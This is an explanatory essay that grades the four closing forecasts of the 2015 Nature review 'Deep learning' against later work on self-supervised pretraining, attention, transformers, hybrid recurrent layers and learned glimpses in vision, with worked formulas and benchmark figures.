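# The closing forecasts of LeCun, Bengio and Hinton's 2015 Nature review "Deep learning"

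## What the 2015 review forecast, and how it can be graded

"Deep learning" is a nine-page review article that Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton published in the journal *Nature* on 28 May 2015. Deep learning is a family of machine-learning methods that use neural networks with many layers. The three researchers explained to scientists in other fields how these methods work and where they had succeeded. LeCun then worked at Facebook and New York University, Bengio at the Université de Montréal, and Hinton at Google and the University of Toronto. They later shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, for their work on neural networks. They ended the review with a four-paragraph section, "The future of deep learning", which contains forecasts about vision, language, reasoning and learning without labels.

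### The field in 2015

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the word "dog", by passing it through layers of simple units. The connections between units have adjustable strengths, called weights. Each layer produces a vector (a list of numbers), which is the network's representation of the input at that stage. A good representation keeps what matters for the task and drops the rest. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton gave the example of the Samoyed, a white dog that resembles a wolf. Two photographs of Samoyeds in different poses can differ in almost every pixel, while a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same pose look nearly alike. Engineers used to design the features that separate such cases by hand. In representation learning, the system finds those features from the raw data.

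Most systems of the time used supervised learning. People attach the right answer, or label, to each training example, and training adjusts the network's weights until its outputs match the labels. Backpropagation works backwards through the layers from the error at the output, using the chain rule of calculus to compute how a tiny change in each weight would alter that error. The training program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this over many small batches of examples. Because the method depends on tiny changes having tiny effects, it cannot by itself train a step where the network makes an all-or-nothing choice. In unsupervised learning, the system has to learn the structure of the data without labels, for instance by compressing images and rebuilding them.

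The convolutional network, or ConvNet, dominated computer vision. It applies the same small feature detectors at every position in an image, so it can recognise a pattern wherever it appears. In the 2012 ImageNet competition, which tested recognition of 1,000 kinds of object, a ConvNet almost halved the error rate of the best competing methods. In their later Turing lecture, *Deep Learning for AI*, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton credited the victory to efficient use of graphics chips and to the more than a million labelled images that Fei-Fei Li and her collaborators had collected.

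For language, researchers used recurrent neural networks (RNNs), which read a sequence one element at a time and keep a running summary in a state vector. To translate English into French, an encoder RNN read the whole English sentence, and a decoder RNN produced French words from the encoder's final state vector. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton called this approach "rather naive" but noted that it had quickly become competitive with the best existing systems.

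Unsupervised learning had revived interest in deep networks around 2006 through pretraining, in which each layer first learned to reconstruct the activity of the layer below, and labelled examples then adapted the whole network to a task. By 2015 researchers needed pretraining only when they had little labelled data. Bengio and colleagues later added that networks of rectified linear units, which output zero for any negative input, had turned out to be easy to train without pretraining.

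### The four forecasts

**Learning without labels.** LeCun, Bengio and Hinton began the closing section by conceding that supervised successes had "overshadowed" unsupervised learning, but wrote that "we expect unsupervised learning to become far more important in the longer term". They argued by analogy with people and animals, who learn how the world is structured mostly by watching it, without being told the name of every object. They cited eight papers from 1995 to 2014, on methods such as Boltzmann machines and denoising autoencoders (networks that learn to repair a corrupted input), but only to support the historical remark that unsupervised learning had helped to revive the field, not the prediction. They did not say which method they favoured.

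This leaves open what counts as unsupervised, and the term was used broadly at the time. Bottou (2011), in *From Machine Learning to Machine Reasoning*, described a language system that he and his colleagues had trained on 900 million words of text. They replaced the middle word of short sequences with a random one and trained a network to tell the genuine sequences from the altered ones. The task needed no hand labelling, and Bottou called it "essentially unsupervised". On that usage, the forecast covers self-supervised learning, in which the training targets come from the data.

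There was also no agreed way to measure progress in unsupervised learning. In *Deep Learning*, a tutorial at the NIPS machine-learning conference later that year, Hinton, Bengio and LeCun (2015) said that recent progress had been mostly in supervised learning. They listed unsupervised learning first among the open problems, with the question "How to evaluate?" beside it.

**Vision.** Human sight samples a scene through the fovea, a small high-resolution patch of the retina, and shifts its gaze according to the task. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton expected "much of the future progress in vision" to come from similar systems that would combine ConvNets with RNNs and "use reinforcement learning to decide where to look", learning by trial from a reward signal rather than from given answers. They acknowledged that systems combining deep learning and reinforcement learning were in their infancy, but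 said these already beat "passive" vision systems at classification and had learned to play many video games.

The claim about classification is based on one paper, *Multiple Object Recognition with Visual Attention* (Ba, Mnih and Kavukcuoglu, 2014), which describes a network that reads house numbers in Google Street View photographs through small crops, or glimpses. The network uses a coarse copy of the whole picture to choose where to start. At each step, an RNN takes in one glimpse, updates its state vector and outputs the coordinates of the next. After three glimpses it outputs a digit, and it repeats this process until it outputs an end marker. To learn where to look, the network tries locations near the predicted coordinates during training and receives a reward when it identifies the right digit.

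On tightly cropped pictures, Ba and colleagues got 3.9% of house numbers wrong, against 3.96% for the best ConvNet. To do this they used two networks, one reading from the left and one from the right, and averaged predictions over several runs. A single network on a single run got 5.1% wrong. On larger pictures with more background around the digits, the two-network system had a clearer lead, with 4.46% wrong against the ConvNet's 5.60%. It also needed only about 2.2 billion arithmetic operations for a picture of that size, compared with 8.5 billion for the ConvNet. This was good evidence that glimpses reduce computation as images grow, but the experiments covered only digits, so extending the result to vision in general was still speculative.

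**Language.** LeCun, Bengio and Hinton expected deep learning to have a large effect on language understanding "over the next few years", the shortest time frame in their forecasts. They also expected RNN systems to become much better once they learned strategies for "selectively attending to one part at a time". They cited two papers, both co-authored by Bengio.

Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, started from a weakness of the encoder–decoder design. The encoder has to squeeze a sentence of any length into one vector of fixed size, and translations got worse as sentences got longer. Their remedy was to keep a vector *h* for every word of the source sentence. Before producing each French word, the decoder gives every source position a score *e*, turns the scores into weights *α* that add up to 1, and takes the weighted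 average:

*c* = *α*₁*h*₁ + *α*₂*h*₂ + … + *α*ₙ*h*ₙ, where *α*ⱼ = exp(*e*ⱼ) / [exp(*e*₁) + … + exp(*e*ₙ)]

This is soft attention. Every step is smooth, so backpropagation can train the scoring together with everything else.

On a test set of 3,003 sentences, the network with attention scored 26.75 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations that runs from 0 to 100. The same kind of network without attention scored 17.82. Even when trained only on sentences of up to 30 words, the network with attention scored 21.50, higher than the network without attention trained on sentences of up to 50 words. Longer training raised the best score to 28.45, still below the 33.30 scored by Moses, a conventional phrase-based system. On sentences without out-of-vocabulary words, the network scored slightly higher than Moses, 36.15 to 35.63. Of the four forecasts, then, this one had the strongest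 evidence when LeCun, Bengio and Hinton made it.

The other paper, *Show, Attend and Tell* (Xu, Ba and colleagues, 2015), applied the idea to pictures, training networks to write captions while attending to different regions of a photograph. Xu and colleagues pointed out that the weights *α* can be read in two ways. In soft attention, a weight is a region's share in a blend. In hard attention, it is the probability that the region is the right place to look, and the network draws a single region at random and ignores the others. Because the draw is an all-or-nothing choice, they trained the hard version with a rule from reinforcement learning. The soft blend equals the average of what the hard version would select over many draws.

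**Reasoning.** The review's last paragraph contains its most ambitious and least specific forecast, that major progress in AI would ultimately come from "systems that combine representation learning with complex reasoning". LeCun, Bengio and Hinton added that the field needed new paradigms to replace "rule-based manipulation of symbolic expressions by operations on large vectors". Symbol manipulation means applying explicit rules to discrete expressions, as in logic, algebra and computer programs. Earlier in the review, they objected to it as a model of thought because a symbol has no useful inner structure and can only be the same as another symbol or different from it. Learned vectors for "Tuesday" and "Wednesday", by contrast, lie close together, so what a network learns about one carries over to the other.

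They cited only Bottou for the vector alternative, and his paper had appeared in a journal by then. He defined reasoning as answering a new question by "algebraically manipulating previously acquired knowledge". Formal logic fits that description, but so do simpler operations such as connecting one trained network to another. He proposed an "association" module that merges two vectors into one of the same size. Applying it repeatedly would reduce a sentence to a single vector, and a "dissociation" module would take the sentence apart again. The two modules would work on vectors much as the basic list operations of the programming language Lisp work on symbols.

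His results were preliminary. He had examined only two-word phrases, using a vocabulary of 1,000 words, and the system placed "two men" near "three men" and "two women". He wrote that how far such manipulations could go was "an entirely open question". LeCun, Bengio and Hinton described somewhat better demonstrations elsewhere in the review. One, still far short of complex reasoning, was a network with an added memory that was given a 15-sentence version of *The Lord of the Rings* and correctly answered "where is Frodo now?".

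Much of this evidence came from LeCun, Bengio and Hinton themselves or from researchers they knew. Bengio worked on both attention papers, Bottou thanked Bengio and LeCun for nearly three years of discussions, and Ba and colleagues thanked Hinton for comments. The three were forecasting the success of research that they and their colleagues were already doing, so they knew early what worked but also had a stake in it.

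### Four questions for each forecast

None of the forecasts has a date, a measure or a probability. A sympathetic reader can nearly always find some sense in which a forecast like that came true, so it helps to fix the tests before looking at what happened. Four questions are enough:

- Did the field move in the direction the authors expected?
- Did the mechanism they named bring the change about?
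- Did the change come within the time they implied?
- What outcome would have counted as failure?

The last question guards against easy credit, since a forecast that no outcome could contradict deserves little.

| Forecast | Time marker | Direction | Named mechanism | What would have counted as failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning without labels | "the longer term" | Unsupervised learning becomes far more important | None beyond unsupervised learning itself | A decade later, leading systems still learn almost entirely from labelled examples |
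| Vision | None | Vision systems choose where to look | ConvNets joined to RNNs, with reinforcement learning | The best systems still process the whole image without choosing |
| Language | "the next few years" | Selective attention makes language systems much better | RNNs that learn to attend | By about 2020, attention has brought no large gain |
| Reasoning | "Ultimately" | Major progress comes from joining learned representations to complex reasoning | Operations on large vectors in place of rules applied to symbols | Major progress comes without complex reasoning, or from hand-written rules |

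The review's time markers need some interpretation. "The next few years" can reasonably be read as running to about 2020. "The longer term" has to mean later than that, and the eleven and a half years to December 2026 are long enough to judge that forecast. "Ultimately" sets no deadline, so the reasoning forecast cannot miss one, and evidence from 2026 can only show whether events so far support it. The review gives no time marker for its vision forecast, but it says such systems were already outperforming others, so allowing them until 2026 is generous.

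Direction and mechanism need separate grades. The language forecast, for example, claimed both that attention would help a great deal and that the networks it helped would be RNNs. A single grade of "right" or "wrong" would not show that the transformer, which Bengio and colleagues later described as dominant in many applications, kept soft attention but dropped recurrence.

The phrase "one part at a time" also complicates grading, because it describes hard attention. The translation network by Bahdanau and colleagues, which "Deep learning" cites, used soft attention, which weighs all the parts at once. They preferred it because a system translating "the man" as "l'homme" must look at both English words, since the form of the French article depends on the noun that follows. It would be pedantic to mark the forecast down for the phrase when the cited work makes the meaning clear.

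The vision forecast doesn't leave that room for interpretation, because LeCun, Bengio and Hinton explicitly named reinforcement learning. A slide in their tutorial listed the two options: soft attention with backpropagation and hard attention with reinforcement learning. The language forecast relied on soft attention and the vision forecast on hard attention, so the two could share a direction and still earn different grades for mechanism.

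## Learning without labels, from 2015 to 2026

### A low point and a bet

When the review appeared, unsupervised learning was close to a low point, because researchers with plenty of labels had dropped the layer-by-layer pretraining of 2006. Bengio and colleagues later distinguished two benefits of this pretraining. It gave the weights a good starting point, which made deep networks easier to train, and it helped networks generalise to examples outside the training set. By 2015 only the second benefit still mattered, mainly when labels were scarce. Much of what a network learned from unlabelled data might be irrelevant to the task, but this was a minor drawback if computing was cheap and labels were expensive.

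Vision researchers had meanwhile found that they could pretrain systems on labeled images. R-CNN, a 2014 system from Jitendra Malik's group at Berkeley, first learned to classify ImageNet photographs and then to locate objects in the smaller PASCAL VOC collection. The gain from pretraining surprised Malik's colleague Alexei Efros, because the two collections had such different categories. Efros (2023), in *"The Revolution Will Not Be Supervised!" (almost) 10 Years Later*, recalled wondering whether the labels had helped or just the extra pictures.

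On 23 September 2014, Efros bet Malik that by the same date in 2015 some method could match or beat R-CNN at PASCAL VOC detection "without the use of any extra, human annotations". The stake was a gelato, and Efros lost. Unlike the forecasts in the review, the bet had a measure, a threshold and a deadline.

One method from that year shows how far off Efros was. Doersch (2015), working with Efros and Abhinav Gupta, cut pairs of neighbouring patches out of photographs and trained a ConvNet to tell which of eight positions the second patch had occupied relative to the first. The photograph itself supplies the answer, and a network that can place a cat's ear relative to its face has learned something about cats. Used inside R-CNN, the pretrained network scored 46.3 out of 100, compared with 40.7 for a network that started from random weights and 54.2 for one pretrained on ImageNet labels. It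 closed about two-fifths of the gap between random weights and labelled pretraining. Goyal (2019), in *Scaling and Benchmarking Self Supervised Visual Representation Learning*, mentioned the gelato bet and wrote that the hope of outperforming supervised pretraining "remains unfulfilled".

### Learning by prediction

Language researchers succeeded sooner, with a simpler task. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it takes the tokens so far and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The training program looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that really comes next, and takes minus the logarithm of that probability as the loss. For a text of *T* tokens, the total is

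*L* = −[log *p*(*x*₁) + log *p*(*x*₂ | *x*₁) + … + log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁)], with *t* = *T* in the last term,

where the bar means "given". Backpropagation then adjusts the weights to make *L* smaller. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" as an example. Suppose that after "I really like" the model gives "chocolate" a probability of 1/8. With logarithms to base 2, that token costs 3 bits. At a probability of 1/2 it would cost 1 bit, and at 1/1,000 about 10. To bring the average down over billions of sentences, the model has to pick up spelling, then grammar, then a good many facts.

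In a variant called masked prediction, the program hides tokens anywhere in a passage and the model fills them in using the words on both sides. Contrastive learning, common in vision, trains a network to produce similar vectors for two crops of the same image and dissimilar vectors for crops of different images. The network does not have to reconstruct any part of an image.

In *L'apprentissage Profond*, his inaugural lecture at the Collège de France in February 2016, LeCun argued that only unsupervised learning could supply enough information to train networks with billions of weights. He estimated that a reward in reinforcement learning gives a few bits once in a while, a label gives from 10 to 10,000 bits per example, and predicting the missing parts of a video gives millions. He compared unsupervised learning to a cake, supervised learning to the icing and reinforcement learning to the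 cherry.

Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2021 that a label for one of *N* categories conveys at most log₂ *N* bits on average. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, so each label carries at most about 10 bits, and its 1.28 million training labels carry at most about 12.8 million bits, or 1.6 megabytes. If each token of text carried only 2 bits, 300 billion tokens would carry 600 billion bits, nearly 50,000 times as much.

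The argument explains why labels run short, but only experiments could show how much of the information in unlabeled data is useful for later tasks. A video of television static, for example, also contains millions of bits per second, but there is nothing in it to learn.

### What the experiments found

The first good evidence in language came within months of the *Nature* review. In *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning* (2015), Andrew Dai and Quoc Le of Google trained RNNs to judge whether film reviews were favourable, using 25,000 labelled reviews and 50,000 unlabelled ones. An RNN that started from random weights got 13.5% of the test reviews wrong. The error rate fell to 7.6% when the RNN first learned to predict the next word, and to 7.2% when it first learned to read a review and reproduce it, slightly better than the previous record of 7.4%.

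OpenAI ran a larger, better controlled test in 2018 with the model now known as GPT-1. Alec Radford and colleagues trained a transformer with 117 million weights to predict the next token in about 7,000 unpublished books, then used labelled examples to adapt it to tasks such as answering questions and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They also trained the same network on the labelled tasks alone. Without pretraining, it averaged 59.9 instead of 74.7 and did worse on every task. Since the network was the same in both cases, the 14.8-point difference must have come from the unlabelled books.

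Later that year Jacob Devlin and colleagues at Google published BERT, a transformer trained by masked prediction to recover a selected 15% of the tokens in a corpus of 3.3 billion words. BERT raised the best score on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, by 7.7 points to 80.5. Using the words on both sides of a gap helped a great deal on some tasks. On a reading-comprehension test, a smaller version of BERT scored 87.9 with masked prediction and 77.8 when trained to predict from left to right.

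Left-to-right prediction had the advantage that the model could write. In 2020, Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI used this ability to test GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights trained on 300 billion tokens, on many tasks. Instead of adapting its weights to each task, they put a description of the task and a few worked examples into the text it was to continue. On one trivia test, it answered 64.3% of the questions correctly with no examples and 71.2% with 64. On SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, it scored 71.8 with 32 examples per task. That beat a BERT model adapted with thousands of labels, which scored 69.0, but was well short of the best adapted system, which scored 89.0. Labels still improved accuracy in 2020, but a system could do many tasks passably with almost none.

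In vision, Efros's prediction came true about four years late. Kaiming He and colleagues at Facebook released MoCo, a contrastive method, in November 2019, and tested it on the same PASCAL VOC collection with newer detectors. A detector trained from random weights reached an average precision of 33.8. Pretraining on ImageNet with labels raised this to 53.5, and pretraining on the same pictures without labels raised it to 55.9. Pretraining without labels on a billion Instagram photographs raised it to 57.2. Training with labels still gave better results in classification. A simple classifier on top of MoCo's fixed features got 60.6% of ImageNet pictures right, compared with about 76% for a supervised network of the same design.

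Even the label-free result depended on human choices. People had selected ImageNet's pictures, most of which show one clear object, and the researchers had decided which changes to a picture, such as cropping or shifting its colours, the network should ignore. Efros noted that choosing those changes "is itself supervision".

### Whether text prediction is what they forecast

The review's section on language describes a network that learns to predict the next word, to show how learned vectors work. The review does not connect this example with its forecast about unsupervised learning, which is based on how people and animals learn by observing the world.

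LeCun's 2016 lecture has the same division. In the part on language, he showed networks that predict a word from its neighbours. Later he said that "we don't know how to do unsupervised learning", with video in mind. The world is unpredictable, so a network trained to minimise the squared error between its guess and the next frame does best by outputting the average of all possible futures. If a ball might roll left or right, the average is a blur across both paths. Text avoids this problem because the vocabulary is finite, so a model can give "left" and "right" a probability of one half each.

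That suggests LeCun at least did not expect next-word prediction to be the answer. But the forecast did not name a method, and "unsupervised learning", as the term was broadly used at the time, includes next-word prediction. LeCun switched to "self-supervised" in 2019 because he found "unsupervised" loaded and confusing. In 2021 Bengio and colleagues presented transformers pretrained to predict missing words as the success story of self-supervised learning, while calling the prediction of video "essentially an unsolved problem". It is fair to credit LeCun, Bengio and Hinton with predicting that learning without labels would become more important, but not with foreseeing which method would make it so.

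LeCun has continued to argue that predicting text is a poor substitute for observing the world. In 2024 he estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and has taken in about 20 megabytes a second through the eyes, or roughly 10¹⁵ bytes. A large language model of the time trained on about 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text, which would take a person many thousands of years to read but is only about a fiftieth of the child's visual data. On this view, text leaves out most of what a child knows about objects, space and cause, because nobody writes it down.

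Language models learned much of this common sense anyway. In the 2016 lecture, LeCun illustrated common sense with the sentence "Gérard picks up his bag and leaves the room". A listener infers that Gérard stood up and walked to the door, and that the bag has gone too. LeCun thought a machine would need a predictive model of the world to do this. Current language models make such inferences routinely, and they learned to do so largely from text. Counting bytes also exaggerates the fifty-fold difference, because much of what reaches the eye is repetition. LeCun's case is stronger for physical skill, where a robot has to predict what its own movements will do.

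LeCun prefers to predict representations instead of pixels. In V-JEPA 2, which he and colleagues at Meta released in June 2025, one network turns a video into vectors and another predicts the vectors of the hidden parts. The vectors can omit details that nobody could predict, such as the exact movement of leaves, which largely avoids the blur that comes from predicting pixels. The team pretrained the system on more than a million hours of internet video, then added fewer than 62 hours of robot recordings so that it could predict the effects of actions. To move an object, the robot compares possible actions and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to a picture of the goal. In laboratories absent from the training data, it picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 65% to 80% of attempts. That is impressive after so little robot data, though the tasks were simple.

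One weakness of predicting representations is that the network can make every prediction correct by giving every video the same vector. LeWorldModel, which LeCun and others published in 2026, prevents this with a penalty that forces the vectors to spread out. It has about 15 million weights and can be trained on a single graphics processor. By then, LeCun had left Meta to found Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, which raised about $1 billion in March 2026 to build world models.

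Other researchers have applied the training method of language models to images. Efros and his collaborators found that masked prediction did not seem to scale for images, so they converted 1.68 billion images into 420 billion visual tokens and trained a model to predict the next token. In 2023 he said that the dream of learning from the natural world instead of text was alive, but "still at the beginning of the journey". V-JEPA 2 is a later advance, but no model trained on video alone has yet had as large an effect as language models.

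### Pretraining in 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist wrote that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). He treats prediction and compression as equivalent, since a file format that uses the model's probabilities can store each token in about −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token.

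The post gives the average loss per token, or log-perplexity, of OpenAI's models before post-training. OpenAI measured it on a fixed sample of its own code that the models had not trained on. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics about 0.76. These figures use natural logarithms, so they correspond to a typical probability for the correct token of 37%, 40% and 47%. The gain looks small partly because it is averaged over every token, including easy ones that the earlier models already predicted well.

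Most of the recent fall in pretraining loss came quickly. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to data from 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The reason is less clear. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied the accumulated research all at once. If so, much of the faster fall is catching up, and extending the steeper line into 2027 would be a mistake. OpenAI has also acknowledged that its test sample is small. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve in December, which also falls over time.

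The flat pretraining loss before 2026 is just as relevant to the forecast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years came from training after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o with the reasoning model o3, the clearest pair in OpenAI's data. The two had roughly equal pretraining losses but capability scores of 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

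A comparison of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, gives a similar result. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that with pretraining quality held constant, reasoning models still improve about half as fast as the leading open-weight models do overall. His 95% interval runs from 35% to 75%, and he cautions that the figure may not apply to the closed laboratories.

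Reinforcement learning's share of training compute has grown accordingly. In OpenAI's first work on training GPT-3 to follow instructions, published in 2022, reinforcement learning took 60 petaflop/s-days, under 2% of the 3,640 used for pretraining. In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 147,000 processor-hours to turn its base model into the reasoning model R1, roughly 5% of the 2.8 million hours used to train the base model. A commenter in *tdko's shortform*, another LessWrong thread, reports that xAI acknowledged spending similar amounts of compute on the two stages for Grok. Laboratories seldom publish such figures, so outsiders can't say what is typical in late 2026. Microsoft AI (2026) reports that it trained its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 with pretraining followed by many thousands of steps of reinforcement learning, but the number of steps alone can't be used to work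 out reinforcement learning's share of the compute.

Pretraining and reinforcement learning would not contribute equal knowledge even with equal spending. Much of the computing in reinforcement learning goes into generating attempts, and each attempt may earn only a right-or-wrong signal. Bengio and colleagues noted in 2021 that a rewarded trial provides even less information about a task than a labelled example does, which is why learning from rewards alone takes so many trials. Starting from a pretrained model reduces the number needed, because some of its attempts are already good and the reward only has to favour them. Raschka similarly describes pretraining as giving the model knowledge and later training as letting the model access it.

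### What people still supply

People still do a good deal of labelling, but now after a model has learned to predict the next token. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, lists three methods that turn such a model into a useful product. Supervised fine-tuning trains it on model answers, human feedback trains it on judgements about which answers are better, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains it on tasks whose answers a program can check. The first two derive directly from supervised learning and need few examples for the effect they have. For its 2022 work on instructions, OpenAI collected about 13,000 demonstrations and rankings of answers to about 33,000 prompts. People preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights trained on this data to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

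In vision, captions have replaced many of the labels. OpenAI's CLIP (2021) learned by matching 400 million pictures from the web to the text that accompanied them. It classified 76.2% of ImageNet pictures correctly without using any of the 1.28 million ImageNet labels, about as well as a standard supervised ConvNet. CLIP and the many image generators that learn from captioned pictures fall between supervised and unsupervised learning, because people wrote the captions describing the pictures, but not to train a machine. Training on pictures alone has since become competitive. Meta's DINOv3 (2025), pretrained on 1.7 billion images without captions, did better than caption-trained models at tasks such as outlining objects.

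Engineers also select and filter the unlabelled text, a form of human guidance that a count of labels misses. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on every combination of the public datasets and model designs of 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient over the period, compared with 3.7 times for better designs. They used relatively easy tests and far less computing than a leading laboratory would, so the ratio may differ at full scale.

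## Attention in language and choosing where to look in vision

Both of the narrower forecasts of 2015 were about selecting parts of an input. The language forecast was about soft attention, which blends the parts, and the vision forecast was about hard attention, which picks some and skips the rest. That difference explains much of why soft attention spread so much faster. GPT-1, BERT and GPT-3 were all transformers, which use soft attention without an RNN.

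### From translation to the transformer

Bahdanau and colleagues' translation model often learned attention weights that made linguistic sense. For example, French reverses the word order of "European Economic Area", and the decoder attended to "Area" while writing "zone", then moved back through the English phrase one word at a time.

The forecast was right even about RNNs for about two years. Google put GNMT, a recurrent translator with attention, into Google Translate in 2016. In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues noted that nearly all attention mechanisms were still used with a recurrent network, and they built a translator without one.

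"Attention Is All You Need" replaced recurrence with attention mainly for speed. A recurrent network can't compute its state at the fiftieth word until it has finished the forty-ninth, so it can't make full use of chips designed to do thousands of calculations at once. Information from the first word also has to survive 49 updates to reach the fiftieth. In a transformer, any position can draw on any other in a single step, and during training the model computes all positions together.

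Each attention layer multiplies a word's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The query of one word is compared with the keys of all the words, and the result decides how much of each value goes into the output:

output = *w*₁*v*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ, where (*w*₁, …, *w*ₙ) = softmax(*q*·*k*₁/√*d*, …, *q*·*k*ₙ/√*d*)

Softmax is the formula that turned scores into weights in the translation network. The number *d* is the length of a key. Without the division by √*d*, long keys would produce very large scores, softmax would give almost all the weight to one word, and training would slow down.

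In the sentence "the dog barked", each word's key might have four components, and the query of "barked" might have dot products of 0, 4 and 2 with the keys of "the", "dog" and "barked". Dividing by √4 gives 0, 2 and 1. The exponentials of these are 1, 7.39 and 2.72, and dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.090, 0.665 and 0.245. If the values are (1, 0), (0, 4) and (2, 2), the output is (0.58, 3.15), so the new vector for "barked" contains mostly information about the dog.

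If the score of "dog" rises from 2 to 2.1, the output moves slightly, to (0.54, 3.21), and backpropagation can use that movement to calculate whether the change helped. A hard version that took only the highest-scoring word would output (0, 4) both before and after, so backpropagation would have no movement to use.

The 2017 transformer ran eight attention calculations in parallel in each layer, so that a word could draw on different words for different purposes. It also added a position signal to each word's vector, because a weighted sum ignores word order.

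Attention had brought a large gain in translation well before 2020. The Transformer scored 28.4 BLEU on English–German, compared with 24.6 for GNMT, and 41.8 on English–French, compared with 39.92. A smaller version reached 27.3 on English–German with about a seventh of GNMT's training computation. The best attention network of 2014 had scored 28.45 on the same English–French test, though with less training data.

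### Recurrent layers return

Full attention takes a lot of computation and memory on long texts. Doubling the length quadruples the number of comparisons, and a model generating text has to store a key and a value for every token so far. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) calculated that at about 32,000 tokens, a standard attention layer needs 512 megabytes for this storage, a common memory-saving version needs 128, and a recurrent layer called Gated DeltaNet needs about 1.

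These layers keep a fixed-size matrix instead of the growing store. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) explains how a close relative, Kimi Delta Attention, updates this matrix. For each new token, the layer retrieves the value stored under the token's key and writes in the difference between that value and the new one, while older contents gradually fade. The matrix is therefore a running summary that changes with every token, which is recurrence in the 2015 sense. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) formally treats linear attention, a simpler relative, as a type of RNN. But the newer layers have linear updates, so they can be trained on many tokens in parallel, which removes the main objection to RNNs from 2017.

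A fixed-size summary still loses details, so most designs combine recurrent layers with full-attention layers, often in a three-to-one ratio. According to *Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs* (2026), the recurrent layers track a changing state over long sequences with little compute, and full attention retrieves exact details that the summary can't hold.

The best controlled evidence comes from Merrill and colleagues, who modified Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion weights. Three-quarters of its layers attended only to a window of recent tokens, and the team replaced those layers with Gated DeltaNet. The hybrid matched the original's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, with 49% fewer training tokens. On a test of retrieval from 64,000 tokens, it scored 76.9 against the original's 70.9, and 85.0 with a newer method for extending the model to long texts. It did slightly worse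 than the original at 4,000 tokens. In April 2026 the team still saw no consensus that the benefits justified the risk of switching.

Some large developers have switched anyway. Alibaba's Qwen models have combined Gated DeltaNet with attention from version 3.5 through 3.8, according to LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) announced a model with 2.8 trillion weights built on Kimi Delta Attention. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that the model finished just behind GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 on many benchmarks, so a model can use recurrence and still perform close to the best.

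The hybrids only partly support the RNN half of the language forecast. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton expected attention to improve recurrent systems, whereas in the hybrids recurrent layers reduce the computation an attention-based system needs and sometimes improve its results. For most of the years between the review and the hybrids, the leading language models had no recurrent layers.

### Learning where to look

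A vision system that chooses a location faces the same problem as in the "dog" example. Ranzato (2014), in *On Learning Where To Look*, pointed out that cropping is not differentiable, so backpropagation can't pass from the error, through the crop, to the network that picked the coordinates. To get round this, his program searched a small grid of locations around the predicted one during training and trained the network towards whichever worked best. He wanted to save computation. Cameras already took pictures of more than 10 million pixels, and ConvNets typically worked on reduced copies about 200 pixels across. His experiments used handwritten digits.

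The more common solution is a policy gradient, the method from reinforcement learning that the review had in mind. The network gives each possible location *a* a probability *π*(*a*), and looking there earns a reward *r*(*a*), for instance 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training tries to raise the average reward, the sum of *π*(*a*)*r*(*a*) over all locations. Its gradient with respect to the network's weights is

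∇ Σ *π*(*a*)*r*(*a*) = Σ *r*(*a*) ∇*π*(*a*) = Σ *π*(*a*) *r*(*a*) ∇log *π*(*a*)

The last step holds because ∇log *π* equals ∇*π*/*π*. The final expression is an average, so the program can estimate it by trying a few locations. It needs the slope of the probabilities, which are smooth, but not the slope of the crop. Suppose it tries four locations and only the first leads to a correct answer. The average reward is 0.25, so the program raises the first location's probability with a strength of 0.75 and lowers the other three with a strength of 0.25 each.

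Learning where to look from rewards works, but the training signal is noisy. A reward indicates whether a glimpse helped but not where a better one would have been, whereas soft attention gets an exact gradient for every position from a single example. Glimpse systems, like RNNs, are also hard to parallelize because each glimpse depends on the one before.

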